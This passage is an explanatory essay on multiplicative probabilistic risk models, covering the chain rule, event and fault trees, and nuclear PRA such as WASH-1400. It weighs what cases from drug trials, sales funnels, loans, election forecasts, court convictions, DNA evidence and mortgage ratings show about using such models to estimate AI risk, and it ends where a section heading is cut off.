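# Whether probabilistic risk models from other industries can be used to assess AI risk

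## What a multiplicative risk model is

A multiplicative risk model estimates the probability of an outcome by dividing the route to it into steps and multiplying the steps' probabilities. Nuclear engineers build such models for reactor accidents, and drug companies for the chance that a new compound reaches the market. Lenders use versions for bad loans, and sales managers for enquiries that turn into contracts. AI risk researchers have borrowed the method. Some use it to rank the ways criminals could use AI in cyberattacks, and others to estimate the probability of a human catastrophe, though those estimates are disputed.

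The arithmetic is simple. Most of the trouble comes from what the numbers being multiplied stand for.

### The chain rule

Take two events, A and B. The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the probability of B once A has happened. Its definition is a ratio:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). Now treat "A and B" as a single event, bring in a third event C, and do the same again:

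P(A and B and C) = P(A and B) × P(C | A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

This is the chain rule. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a NASA manual by Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), extends it to any number of events by adding one factor for each new event, which is that event's probability given all the earlier ones. The rule is a theorem that follows from the definition of conditional probability and assumes nothing about the world, so it holds for card draws, pump failures and government decisions. Objecting to the multiplication itself therefore cannot refute a multiplicative model.

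A second formula, P(A) × P(B) × P(C), leaves out the conditions. An analyst may use it only when the events are independent, meaning that learning that some of them happened does not change the probability of the others. Many events are not independent. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the examples of a resistor that overheats, which makes a nearby transistor more likely to fail, and rain on Tuesday, which depends on Monday's weather.

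The handbook also gives an example in which two cards are drawn from a pack without replacement. The probability of getting at least one ace is 0.149, and the probability of getting at least one king is the same. Multiplying them gives 0.022 for getting both an ace and a king, but the correct probability is 0.012, because an ace uses up one of the two draws and leaves only one for the king. Putting the first card back would not make these two events independent, although the handbook invites the reader to argue that it would. It would make the two *draws* independent, but there would still be only two of them, so the correct probability would again be 0.012 and the product 0.022. Since a handbook on the subject can make this mistake with playing cards, a claim of independence about anything more complicated deserves some suspicion.

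### A drug on its way to approval

Clinical trials are a good everyday example because their success rates have been measured. A new drug goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase I began as a safety check, mostly in healthy volunteers; Phase II tests whether the drug seems to work in patients; Phase III repeats that test on a larger scale. A regulator then reviews the evidence. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) gives the success rate at each stage between 2014 and 2023 for 10,954 development programmes, each for one drug aimed at one disease. The right-hand column below applies those rates to 1,000 imaginary programmes.

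| Stage | Success rate among programmes that reach it | Programmes left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% | 473 |
| Phase II | 28.0% | 132 |
| Phase III | 55.0% | 73 |
| Regulator's review | 91.8% | 67 |

The overall chance of approval is 0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 = 0.067, or 6.7%. The same series gave 7.9% for 2011–2020, and 10.4% in its first edition, published in 2014.

Every rate in the middle column is conditional. The 55% for Phase III, for example, is the rate among programmes that had already got through Phases I and II. By the chain rule, the product of these rates is correct whether or not the stages are independent. An analyst might instead record the share of *all* starting programmes that clear each stage: 47.3%, 13.2%, 7.3% and 6.7%. Those shares are also accurate, but their product is 0.03%, which is too low by a factor of about 220. Hardly anyone would make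 this mistake with clinical trials, because the industry publishes its rates in conditional form. Without such data, the estimator has to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened, and can easily slip back into estimating for the world as it is today.

The 6.7% is correctly multiplied, but it describes a hypothetical drug with the decade's average odds at each stage and may not be right for a particular drug. Chancellor puts the chance of approval at 19.1% for blood diseases and 4.7% for cancer, so a company with a cancer drug should use the rates for cancer drugs. Statisticians call the set of past cases used to estimate a probability its reference class. The rates also change over time. Phase I success fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23, in part because companies now look for signs of efficacy earlier and drop weak candidates sooner. Since the calculation includes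 every programme that advanced or stopped during the decade, the programmes in the Phase III row mostly differ from those in the Phase I row.

### Event trees and fault trees

A drug must complete every step of a single route to approval, but an accident can usually happen by several routes, so multiplying the probabilities of one route's steps gives the probability of that route only. Engineers draw two kinds of diagram to keep track of the other routes.

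An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches forward through the success or failure of each later step. Suppose that a pipe carrying cooling water to a reactor breaks once in 1,000 years. After a break, the emergency pump fails to start one time in 100. When the pump fails, the operators fail to bring in a backup one time in 10. (These numbers are invented.) The tree has three endings:

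- The pump starts: 0.001 × 0.99 = 990 times in a million years.
- The pump fails and the operators bring in the backup: 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 9 times in a million years.
- The pump and the operators both fail: 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = once in a million years.

The frequencies of the endings add up to 1,000 in a million years, the frequency of the broken pipe, as they must. Each path through the tree is a small multiplicative model with conditional probabilities at its branches. The first number in each path is a frequency per year, not a probability, so the result is also a frequency. A full study does the same for other initiating events. Analysts then add up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in a damaged reactor core, according to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, an explainer from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

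A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from an unwanted outcome back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. It joins these causes mainly with AND gates, which pass a failure upward only if all their inputs fail, and OR gates, which do so if any input fails. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a set of NASA training slides by Siriwardana, gives the example of a small system with a tank, a pump, two check valves and other valves that back each other up. Each backed-up valve has a one in 1,000 probability of failing. An AND gate joins the failures of two such valves, so the probability that both fail is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

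The whole system fails if any one of eight items fails, so the items are joined by an OR gate. Four are such pairs of valves, with a failure probability of one in a million per pair. The other four are two check valves at one in a million each, the tank at 0.1 in a million and the pump at 10 in a million. These probabilities add up to 16.1 in a million. The pump accounts for more than 60% of that, so an engineer with money for one improvement would start with the pump.

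Adding the inputs of an OR gate gives an approximation. The exact rule for two events is P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), because plain addition double-counts the case in which both happen. With probabilities of a few in a million, the correction is negligible. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that addition stays within about ten percent of the true value when each probability is below 0.1, and that it errs on the high side. This holds for two independent events at 0.09 each, where the sum is 0.18 and the exact figure is 0.172. For ten such events, however, the sum is 0.90 and the exact figure is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or 0.61. The exact formula is therefore necessary when the method is carried from valves to a subject where single steps have probabilities of 20% or 50%.

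The two factors in the valve example's AND gate are equal only if the valves fail independently. Siriwardana warns that the probability of two similar parts failing together is often greater than the product of their separate probabilities. The same design, maintenance crew or heat can disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose that after one valve has failed, the other fails one time in 20. The pair then fails with a probability of 0.001 × 0.05, or 50 in a million, which is fifty times the earlier figure. Assuming independence makes the product far too low here, whereas it made the product too high in the playing-card example. This is dangerous in a safety calculation because it understates the risk.

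### Probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA, is the engineering practice of finding the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimating their frequency and consequences, mostly with event trees and fault trees. The National Research Council's *Uses of Risk Analysis to Achieve Balanced Safety in Building Design* (1991) breaks the work into five stages:

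1. Identify the hazards and how often each occurs.
2. Lay out what could go wrong after each hazard, in what order and with what damage (the event tree).
3. Work out which component failures could bring about each event in those sequences (the fault tree).
4. Put numbers into both kinds of tree, and rank the scenarios and components by how much they contribute.
5. Calculate how uncertain the result is, given the doubt about the numbers that went in.

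For nuclear plants, the chain can be long. A Level 1 assessment stops at damage to the reactor core, Level 2 continues to the release of radioactive material, and Level 3 continues to the harm that material does to people and land. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes the uncertainties as relatively small at Level 1, where the protective systems are well understood, and largest at Level 3, where the results depend on factors such as wind.

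The practice came out of the American weapons and space programmes. NASA (2018) traces fault trees to Boeing and Bell Labs, which developed them in the late 1950s and early 1960s to evaluate launch systems for nuclear weapons. Stamatelatos and colleagues recount that a calculation early in the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low chance of sending astronauts to the moon and bringing them back. NASA therefore abandoned such calculations and relied on qualitative methods until after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In nuclear power, the US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large application of both fault trees and event trees, and the industry took up PRA after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

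### The dispute over AI

Whether any of this applies to AI is now a practical question. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model "systemic" risks by "state of the art" methods, but does not define them. Developers therefore have to choose a method, and PRA is the obvious one to borrow. The debate over whether to borrow it centers on three questions.

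NASA (2016) lists nuclear power, aerospace, transport, chemicals and medicine as industries that have used probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) successfully. But an industry can use a method for decades without finding out whether its numbers are right, especially when the accidents in question are rare. After the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima, critics complained that PRAs gave much lower frequencies for major accidents than a simple count of actual accidents worldwide, and that the assessments had not predicted the Fukushima scenario. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) report in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* that one commissioner of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission thought the first complaint rested on an oversimplified analysis and the second on a misunderstanding of what such models are.

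Some people in the debate about AI distrust multiplicative models, partly because a forecast that used one put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy, by 2043 at 0.4%. Critics say such forecasts commit what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, had already called the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which a forecaster splits an outcome into many steps and gives each too low a probability, so that almost anything looks improbable. Sceptics take this as evidence about the method, while defenders reply that it is evidence only about particular models. Defenders can add that NASA avoided the whole approach for some twenty years because of one unwelcome figure.

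Jackson and colleagues observe that classical probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) assumes analysts can say in advance, at least broadly, how a system might fail. This assumption suits machines whose parts and limits engineers know well, but it suits AI systems much less because they serve general purposes in open-ended settings and their inner workings are opaque. A lack of data is a related difficulty. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil risk assessor writes that safety engineers usually have years or decades of records and detailed causal models, whereas "Frontier AI labs have benchmarks." The piece gives its author's own view and comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI.

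Jackson and colleagues describe one way to adapt the tradition to AI. It places each risk in a broad band and records the assumptions behind it, whereas a reactor study would derive a single probability from past failures.

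## What use and misuse in other fields show about the method

People who defend multiplicative models of AI risk usually begin with precedent, pointing out that such models are common in other industries. They say it would be strange to abandon the practice because one well-known forecaster embarrassed himself with it. Critics cite a failed election forecast, two criminal convictions that higher courts threw out, and the ratings behind the 2008 financial crisis. Since both sides can point to real cases, it helps to look at what people multiplied in each one, where the mistake lay and how it was discovered.

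### Sales funnels and bad loans

Kaufman makes a clear version of the argument in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, a blog post defending his estimate of how likely cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) is to work. Yudkowsky had called that estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" and used it as an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. Kaufman answers in part that salespeople make such estimates all the time. They call the chain of steps from first contact to purchase a conversion funnel.

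Suppose that 10,000 people visit a software company's website in a month. Of these, 5% leave an email address, 20% of those agree to a call, and 25% of the calls end in a contract. The forecast is 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 25 contracts. (The numbers are invented.)

Kaufman claims that funnel estimates "do pretty well" and beat a direct guess at the overall rate, but he gives no figures. The claim is still plausible, though for reasons that have little to do with multiplication. The sales manager counts each rate among the customers who reached that stage, so the rates are automatically conditional. The manager can also test the estimate on another 10,000 visitors next month. If the company doubles its traffic with cheap adverts, the new visitors will probably be less interested than the old ones, and last month's 20% and 25% will be too high. A manager who forecast 50 contracts and got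 32 learns this within weeks and can see which stage fell short.

The cryonics estimate has the same form. Kaufman made each guess on the condition that nothing earlier in the list had gone wrong. For instance, he estimated the chance of his cryonics organisation failing in a world where society had not collapsed. But nobody has ever revived a frozen person, so his guesses for the later stages aren't based on observed frequencies, and there will be no such data to correct them soon. Multiplying the conditional probabilities is valid because the chain rule is a theorem, but the success of funnels doesn't show that anyone can estimate those probabilities well for stages nobody has seen. Kaufman partly concedes this. He says the difficulty of imagining that several surprising things have already happened is a real downside, and a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

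*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) arrives at a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence) by multiplying probability estimates for ten necessary steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders presented a different sort of precedent with this forecast, their own records as forecasters. Sanders had won prizes in several tournaments, including one on science and technology with about 10,000 entrants. His record is decent evidence that he can put sensible probabilities on single questions that resolve within months or a few years, such as how efficient a new kind of solar cell will be by a given date. But his record doesn't test whether multiplying ten estimates can forecast an event twenty years away, and Sanders himself told a sceptical reader not to put much weight on it.

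Banks have a stronger case than either. A lender's standard formula for the loss it should expect on a loan is

expected loss = probability of default × exposure × share lost

where the exposure is what the borrower owes at the moment of default, and the share lost is the part of it that the bank never recovers. Only the first factor is a probability, so the answer is a sum of money. Take a bank that has lent $10,000 to each of 10,000 customers. If it expects 2% of them to default within the year, and to lose 45% of what each defaulter owes, it should expect to lose 0.02 × $10,000 × 0.45 = $90 per loan, or $900,000 in all.

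The default rate and the share of a loan lost in a default are not independent. In a recession more borrowers default, and the houses and machines that the bank seizes also sell for less. Suppose that good and bad years are equally common. In a good year 1% of borrowers default and the bank loses 30% of what they owe; in a bad year the figures are 5% and 60%. The average default rate is then 3% and the average share lost is 45%, which multiply to 1.35% of the money lent. The true average loss is (0.01 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.60) / 2 = 1.65%, so the simple product is 18% too low.

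The solution is to average the share lost over *defaults*, most of which happen in bad years. That average is 55%, and 0.03 × 0.55 gives the correct 1.65%. Basel II, the 2004 agreement on how much capital international banks must hold, deals with the same problem by requiring banks to estimate the share lost in a downturn. It also requires at least five years of data for estimating a default rate. Bankers got the dependence right because they had lived through recessions and had the records, not because they were clever about probability.

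### Trump's six stages

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. The stages were the summer free-for-all, heavier scrutiny in the autumn, the Iowa and New Hampshire votes, the thinning of the field, the collection of delegates, and the endgame before the convention. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance of surviving each stage, and therefore about a 2% chance of winning the nomination (0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016).

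Nate Silver later raised his estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination to "higher than 0 but (considerably) less than 20 percent", according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. After Ted Cruz dropped out, Silver wrote that Trump was going to win and that "we basically got the Republican race wrong."

Silver's mistake was to assign 50% to every stage. Six is not an outrageous number of stages, and the multiplication is correct. But a candidate who has led all summer, kept his lead under scrutiny and won New Hampshire has a better than even chance of surviving the thinning of the field, because by then his rivals are the ones dropping out. If the first stage stays at 50% and the later ones rise to 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 90%, the product is 13%. Those figures are only illustrative, and they still make Trump an outsider, but a reader would treat a one-in-eight chance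 very differently from a one-in-sixty-four chance.

Under Silver's model, one factor of 0.5 dropped out each time Trump cleared a stage, so after Iowa and New Hampshire his chance should have been 0.5³, or 12.5%. *Did data journalism lose*, a post on the rival forecasting site Princeton Election Consortium, judges that his nomination was "near-inevitable" by early February. The gap between these estimates shows how far the later 50% figures were from being conditional probabilities. The post also complains that FiveThirtyEight had *committed* to the six-stages theory, holding to it when polls were giving reasons to drop it.

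Trump's win was about eight times as probable on the 13% estimate as on the 1.6% one, which is respectable evidence for the higher estimate. It is much weaker evidence against multiplying probabilities, because people who multiplied nothing also did badly. "Like most pundits – and most political scientists – I did not see this one coming," wrote Mayer (2015) in *Why Trump*. Silver later described his early odds as educated guesses with no statistical model behind them. He probably shared the general belief that Trump could not last and turned it into a number using the six stages.

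### Two convictions

The courtroom cases are worse, because in them the product itself did the persuading. In 1964 someone pushed over an elderly woman in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. Witnesses described a young white woman with a blond ponytail, who ran off and got into a partly yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and a moustache. The police arrested Malcolm and Janet Collins, a married couple who fitted the description. The identifications were shaky, so the prosecutor called a college mathematics instructor to explain the product rule, the rule that the probabilities of independent events multiply. The prosecutor then supplied the probabilities himself:

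| Characteristic | Prosecutor's figure |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1 in 10 |
| Man with a moustache | 1 in 4 |
| Woman with a ponytail | 1 in 10 |
| Woman with blond hair | 1 in 3 |
| Black man with a beard | 1 in 10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1 in 1,000 |

The product of the six figures is 1 in 12 million, and the jury convicted both defendants. The California Supreme Court reversed Malcolm Collins's conviction in *People v. Collins* (1968) and identified several mistakes. Nobody had offered evidence for the six figures or shown that the characteristics were independent, and some plainly are not. Most men with beards also have moustaches. If nine in ten do, the factor for the moustache should be 0.9 instead of 0.25, which alone changes 1 in 12 million to 1 in 3.3 million. The figure for interracial couples also partly repeats information already included in the figures for a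 Black man and a blond woman.

The court's other objection would hold even if all six figures were right. Their product is the chance that a couple picked at random fits the description, whereas the jury needed the chance that *this* couple, who did fit, had committed the robbery. An appendix to the opinion works through an example in which about 12 million couples could have been in the area. On average, one of them fits the description. The chance that none fits is about 37%, as is the chance that exactly one does, and the chance that two or more fit is 26%. The witnesses saw such a couple, which rules out "none". That leaves a probability of 0.26 / 0.63, a little over 40%, that at least one other couple also fitted, so the description fell far short of proving guilt even on the prosecutor's figures.

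Thirty-one years later, much the same reasoning helped send Sally Clark, an English solicitor, to prison. Prosecutors charged her with murdering her two baby sons, who had died in 1996 and 1998. Roy Meadow, an eminent paediatrician, told the jury that the chance of two cot deaths (sudden, unexplained deaths) in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. He got this figure by squaring a rate of 1 in 8,543 from a national study.

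Squaring the probability is valid only if a first cot death in a family makes a second no more likely. But brothers share genes, a home and parents, so a single hidden cause could kill both, just as a shared fault can disable two valves. If one cot death made another ten times as likely, the figure would be 1 in 7.3 million. The 1 in 8,543 was also doubtful. It applied to households with an income, no smokers and a mother over 26, all of which lower the risk, and it didn't account for both babies being boys, which raises it.

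The Royal Statistical Society said in 2001 that the figure of 1 in 73 million had no statistical basis. It also warned against reading the figure as the chance that Clark was innocent. It is also extremely rare for a mother to murder two of her babies, so the jury needed to know whether that was more or less likely than two cot deaths. Ray Hill, a mathematician at the University of Salford, later estimated that double cot deaths outnumber double infant murders by about nine to one.

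An appeal court upheld the conviction in 2000. A second appeal court quashed it in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had failed to disclose laboratory results, but the judges said the statistics would probably have been reason enough to quash it on their own.

### DNA evidence

A forensic DNA match uses the same product rule that the prosecutor misused in the Collins trial. At each site on the genome that a laboratory examines, a person inherits one variant from each parent. If one variant makes up 10% of the copies of a site in the population and another makes up 20%, the share of people who carry that pair is 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04. (The factor of 2 accounts for the fact that either parent could have supplied either variant.) For ten such sites, the product is 0.04¹⁰, or about 1 in 95 trillion.

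This calculation assumes that the two variants at a site are independent of each other and that each site is independent of the others. In 1991 the population geneticists Richard Lewontin and Daniel Hartl disputed both assumptions in the journal *Science*. They argued that people tend to marry within ethnic and regional groups and that variant frequencies may differ between those groups, so multiplying average frequencies for a broad category such as "Caucasian" could give a badly wrong result. Some American courts then refused to admit match probabilities as evidence.

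What happened next is the part missing from the Collins and Clark cases, because people went and collected data. In 1992 a committee of the National Research Council proposed a stopgap, which was to use for each variant the highest frequency found in any major group, or 10% if that was higher. Meanwhile the FBI gathered variant frequencies from populations around the world. A second committee concluded in 1996 that the subgroups mattered less than critics had feared. It dropped the stopgap and kept the product rule with a correction. For a person who has inherited the same variant from both parents, the uncorrected share is p², where p is the variant's frequency. The corrected share is

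p² + p(1 − p)θ

where θ measures how far the population divides into subgroups. With p = 0.1 and θ = 0.01, the share rises from 0.0100 to 0.0109. In 1999 the California Supreme Court, the same court that had reversed Collins's conviction, accepted the product rule for DNA in *People v. Soto*.

Large DNA databases allow a more direct test of the assumption that matches at different sites are independent. In the mid-2000s a search of Arizona's offender database, which held about 65,000 profiles, found 122 pairs of people who matched at nine of the thirteen sites then in use. That is roughly what independence predicts, though defence lawyers took it as a sign that the official probabilities were far too small. 65,000 people make about 2.1 billion pairs, and there are 715 ways to choose nine sites out of thirteen. If two unrelated people match at any given site about 7.5% of the time, which is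 a fair average for those sites, independence predicts around 80 such pairs. The actual count should be higher because the sites vary in how often people match and the database contained relatives. If independence had failed badly, the search would have found thousands of pairs.

The rule still fails when its assumption is false. If the other suspect is the defendant's brother, the chance that he shares a given pair of variants rises from 0.04 to (1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.04) / 4, or 0.335, using the frequencies above. Over ten sites, the chance of a match rises from 1 in 95 trillion to 1 in 56,000. Neither figure includes the chance that someone in the laboratory swapped two samples, which must be far greater than 1 in 95 trillion. Forensic scientists know about both problems and can allow for them, which is the main difference between them and the prosecutor in 1964.

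### Mortgage securities

The ratings of mortgage securities before 2008 are the hardest case for anyone who relies on precedent, because the people multiplying the probabilities were professionals in an industry that had used credit models for decades.

A bank pools thousands of home loans and sells claims on the repayments in layers. The bottom layer takes the first losses, and the top layer loses money only if a large share of the loans go bad. The safety of the top layer therefore depends almost entirely on whether borrowers default together. Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* illustrates this with five mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and a security that fails only if all five default. The chance of failure is 0.05⁵, or 1 in 3.2 million, if the defaults are independent, but 1 in 20 if the loans always default together.

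The true probability lies somewhere between, and even mild-sounding assumptions put it far from the figure for independent loans. Suppose there is a 10% chance that house prices fall nationwide, and each loan has a 32% chance of defaulting if they do and a 2% chance otherwise. The average is still 5% per loan, so looking at the loans one at a time would reveal no difference. But the chance that all five default is now about 0.10 × 0.32⁵, or 1 in 3,000, which is about a thousand times higher than if the loans were independent.

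The rating agencies included correlations between securities in their models but set them too low. Mortgage securities had no long record of defaults, and house prices had been rising across most of the country. The US commission that investigated the crisis found that Moody's had relied largely on its analysts' judgement to set the correlations. It also found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Silver reports that Standard & Poor's had put the five-year default rate of its top-rated collateralised debt obligations (securities built out of slices of other securities) at about 0.12%, but about 28% of them defaulted. The ratings also failed because lenders had become careless and because the agencies earned their fees from the firms whose products they rated.

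The agencies had a long and fairly good record of rating corporate bonds, and they gave the new products the same letter grades. Investors took AAA to mean what it always had, even though the agencies' record didn't cover the new products. A company that cites the record of PRA in nuclear power when it publishes a risk estimate for an AI system invites the same mistake.

### What a failure proves, and what long use proves

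A misuse counts against the method only if its users typically make that error, or if nobody could catch it. Such errors can usually be caught. A reader could have found the ones in Collins and Clark from the transcript by asking where each number came from and whether learning one fact would change the next probability. These questions require no outcome data or special mathematics, and a reviewer can ask them about an AI risk model on the day it is published.

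The first condition is more worrying. The Collins prosecutor, Meadow and the rating agencies all treated events as more independent than they were, so each product came out too small, and they were not all amateurs. The bank example and the paired valves go wrong in the same direction, though the aces and kings do not. If the steps of a model could share a cause, a reviewer should presume that the model overstates their independence until its author shows otherwise. Such a model will understate the chance of an accident if it multiplies safeguard failures, or the chance that a new technology arrives if it multiplies the steps towards it.

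A risk model's long use in a field counts in its favour only if outcomes were observed often enough to correct its estimates. The fields that defenders cite differ enormously in how often this happens.

| Field | Outcomes that come back | What they can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sales funnels | Hundreds or thousands a month | Every stage and the final product |
| Bank loans | Thousands a year, but a severe recession only occasionally | Default rates quickly, bad-year losses slowly |
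| Drug approval | About 11,000 programmes in ten years | The success rate at each stage |
| DNA matching | Billions of pairs of profiles | Independence between sites, but not laboratory mix-ups |
| Nuclear power | Many pump and valve failures, very few damaged cores | Component failure rates, but hardly the total |
| Top-rated mortgage securities | Almost none for years, then a great many at once | The correlations, too late |
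| Presidential nominations | One per party every four years | Very little |
| Transformative AI by 2043 | One, though some of the steps will resolve earlier | Some of the steps |

Nuclear power, the field AI developers hear about most often, falls in the middle of this table. Engineers have excellent records of pump failures, but they can't have equally good records of meltdowns because there hasn't been enough operating time. If a kind of accident never happens in *n* plant-years, then with 95% confidence its rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a claim of less than one accident in 10,000 plant-years, an operator would therefore need 30,000 plant-years without one. All the world's power reactors together have run for roughly 20,000, with several meltdowns. Decades of use have therefore tested the inputs to a reactor PRA, and some of the accident sequences, far better than its overall risk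 estimate. The PRA is still valuable because engineers can use it to decide which pump to replace. But this is a different achievement from a sales manager's, even though "industry has used this for fifty years" could describe either one.

### Hand-picked examples

All of this reasoning relies on a few hand-picked cases, so the evidence is thin. Kaufman makes a similar point about his own exchange with Yudkowsky. He notes that Yudkowsky gave two examples of the approach failing, Silver's forecast and Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, and nobody can score the cryonics estimate yet. Kaufman added funnels as an example of the approach working, wrote that "it would be better to get a lot more examples", and asked his readers for some. They suggested another breakdown of cryonics, forecasters in the Good Judgment Project tournament, and a charity evaluator that was planning the size of a study.

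The cases that come to mind are also a biased sample. Collins and Clark are famous because a tiny number helped to put someone in prison, while a loan officer's roughly correct estimate goes unreported. Funnels have the opposite bias, since Kaufman chose them because they work. Relying on single results makes things worse, because anyone who judged predictive models of voters by the latest campaign would have trusted them after 2012 and dismissed them after 2016. According to Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*, many people credited Barack Obama's wins in 2008 and 2012 to such models, but in 2016 Ted Cruz, the candidate who took up these techniques earliest and most thoroughly, lost to Trump.

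A fair test would need a complete set of multi-step forecasts, all written down before the outcomes, each paired with the same person's direct estimate of the same outcome. The set would not have to be huge. If fifty forecasts of 2% each are right, about one of the fifty events should happen, and the chance of five or more is only about 1 in 300. If multiplying typically makes outcomes look five times too improbable, about five should happen. Neither Kaufman nor Yudkowsky had such a set. Even a good one would consist mostly of questions that resolve within a few years, and forecasters get the most practice on those.

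## Checking whether a new technology meets the conditions

Reactor engineers in the early 1970s, NASA in the first years of the Space Shuttle, and the US Department of Homeland Security after 2001 all had to estimate the probability of a disaster that had rarely or never happened. Outside reviewers later examined each estimate in detail, and the reactor and Shuttle estimates can now be compared with some actual outcomes. The mistakes differed in each case, and together they give a list of conditions for trusting a multiplicative model of a new technology.

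### An accident nobody had seen

In 1957, researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear programme, polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year. It also admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

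Fifteen years later the commission tried to calculate it. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people, who spent three years and about $4 million on the study. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, which engineers usually call WASH-1400, after its report number.

The team had about 200 reactor-years of American commercial experience (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and no core had melted in that time. By the 3/*n* rule, that record supports only a claim of less than one core melt in 67 reactor-years. The team therefore built its estimate from individual failures. It traced thousands of accident paths with event trees, and its fault trees used the failure rates of pumps, pipes and valves and the error rates of operators and maintenance crews. It added up the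 frequencies of the paths that ended in melted fuel and got about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. The team thought this figure could be wrong by a factor of five either way, which gives a range from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000.

Experience alone supported a figure of 1 in 67. The study claimed 1 in 20,000, and the 300-fold difference depended entirely on its model.

The team then examined 140,000 combinations of possible radioactive releases, weather records and census data. For 100 reactors, it estimated the chance of an accident that quickly killed 1,000 people or more at one in a million per year. According to the executive summary, a meteorite was about as likely to do the same.

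### What the Lewis review kept

In response to heavy criticism of the study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed seven reviewers in 1977, led by the physicist Harold Lewis. The group included past critics and defenders of the study, as well as people who had been neither. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound. They thought it a mistake to call event and fault trees fundamentally flawed, since the trees only implement logic. They could not tell whether the estimate of 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error range, a factor of five, was too small, and they declined to give another figure.

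The reviewers could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low because they had found errors in both directions. The team had used cautious regulatory assumptions throughout and had not accounted for operators' ability to improvise, both of which made the estimate too high. In 1975, for example, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling, and the operators kept the core covered with pumps meant for other purposes. Accident sequences that nobody had thought of and failures with a shared cause made the estimate too low. For the failure of three neighbouring control rods, the team had taken one in a billion as the geometric midpoint between one in a trillion and one in a million, an arbitrary step that the reviewers wrote "boggles the mind".

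The team had claimed that it was unlikely to have missed an important type of accident. Its best argument was that a reactor can release a large amount of radioactivity only if the fuel melts, and engineers understand how it can melt. Lewis and colleagues replied that no tree can be mathematically complete, so an analyst should ask whether any omitted accident sequence would double the total. Nobody had found such a sequence in the three years since publication. But the reviewers did not believe the team's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk. One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with much confidence that the true rate was far below the limit set by experience.

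The inputs were a separate problem. To defend its fault trees, the team had published 50 cases in which the observed failure rate came within a factor of four of the predicted one. The reviewers noticed that these cases were simple devices, such as meters and switches, where the prediction depends on a single component with a known failure rate. The comparison therefore tested the component data but hardly tested the trees. The reviewers were fairly comfortable with educated guesses, noting that final racetrack odds match the results remarkably well over the long run. They worried about guesses about events nobody had any experience with, such as the bursting of the steel vessel that holds the core.

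The team had also studied only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. Many of those lacked a device that automatically stops certain pumps. In the boiling-water reactor the team studied, this device cut the calculated chance of a melted core after a failed shutdown by a factor of ten. Rasmussen's team knew that such differences mattered, but it was less careful about differences between existing reactors than about those between existing and future ones. Its summary warns readers not to multiply the risk per reactor by the 1,000 reactors then expected for the year 2000, because those would be different and, the team thought, safer.

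In 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's executive summary and said it did not regard the study's figure for overall risk as reliable. WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, has often quoted this statement. The commission now says the summary expressed far more certainty than the limited data justified.

The ranking of accidents held up much better than the total. The team had found that a problem with check valves was the largest contributor to core melt in the pressurised-water reactor it studied, and by 1978 the owners of the affected reactors had dealt with it. The team also showed that small leaks and "transients", meaning ordinary disturbances that require the reactor to shut down, contributed more to core damage than sudden breaks of very large pipes, because they happen so much more often (Boyer, Cross and colleagues,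 2018, *Modeling the Risk of U.S. Offshore Oil & Gas Exploration-Well Drilling*, a comparison of three industries' risk models). Regulators had concentrated on the large breaks, and Lewis's group complained that the commission had still not moved its research and inspections to match these findings.

### Three Mile Island and the count since

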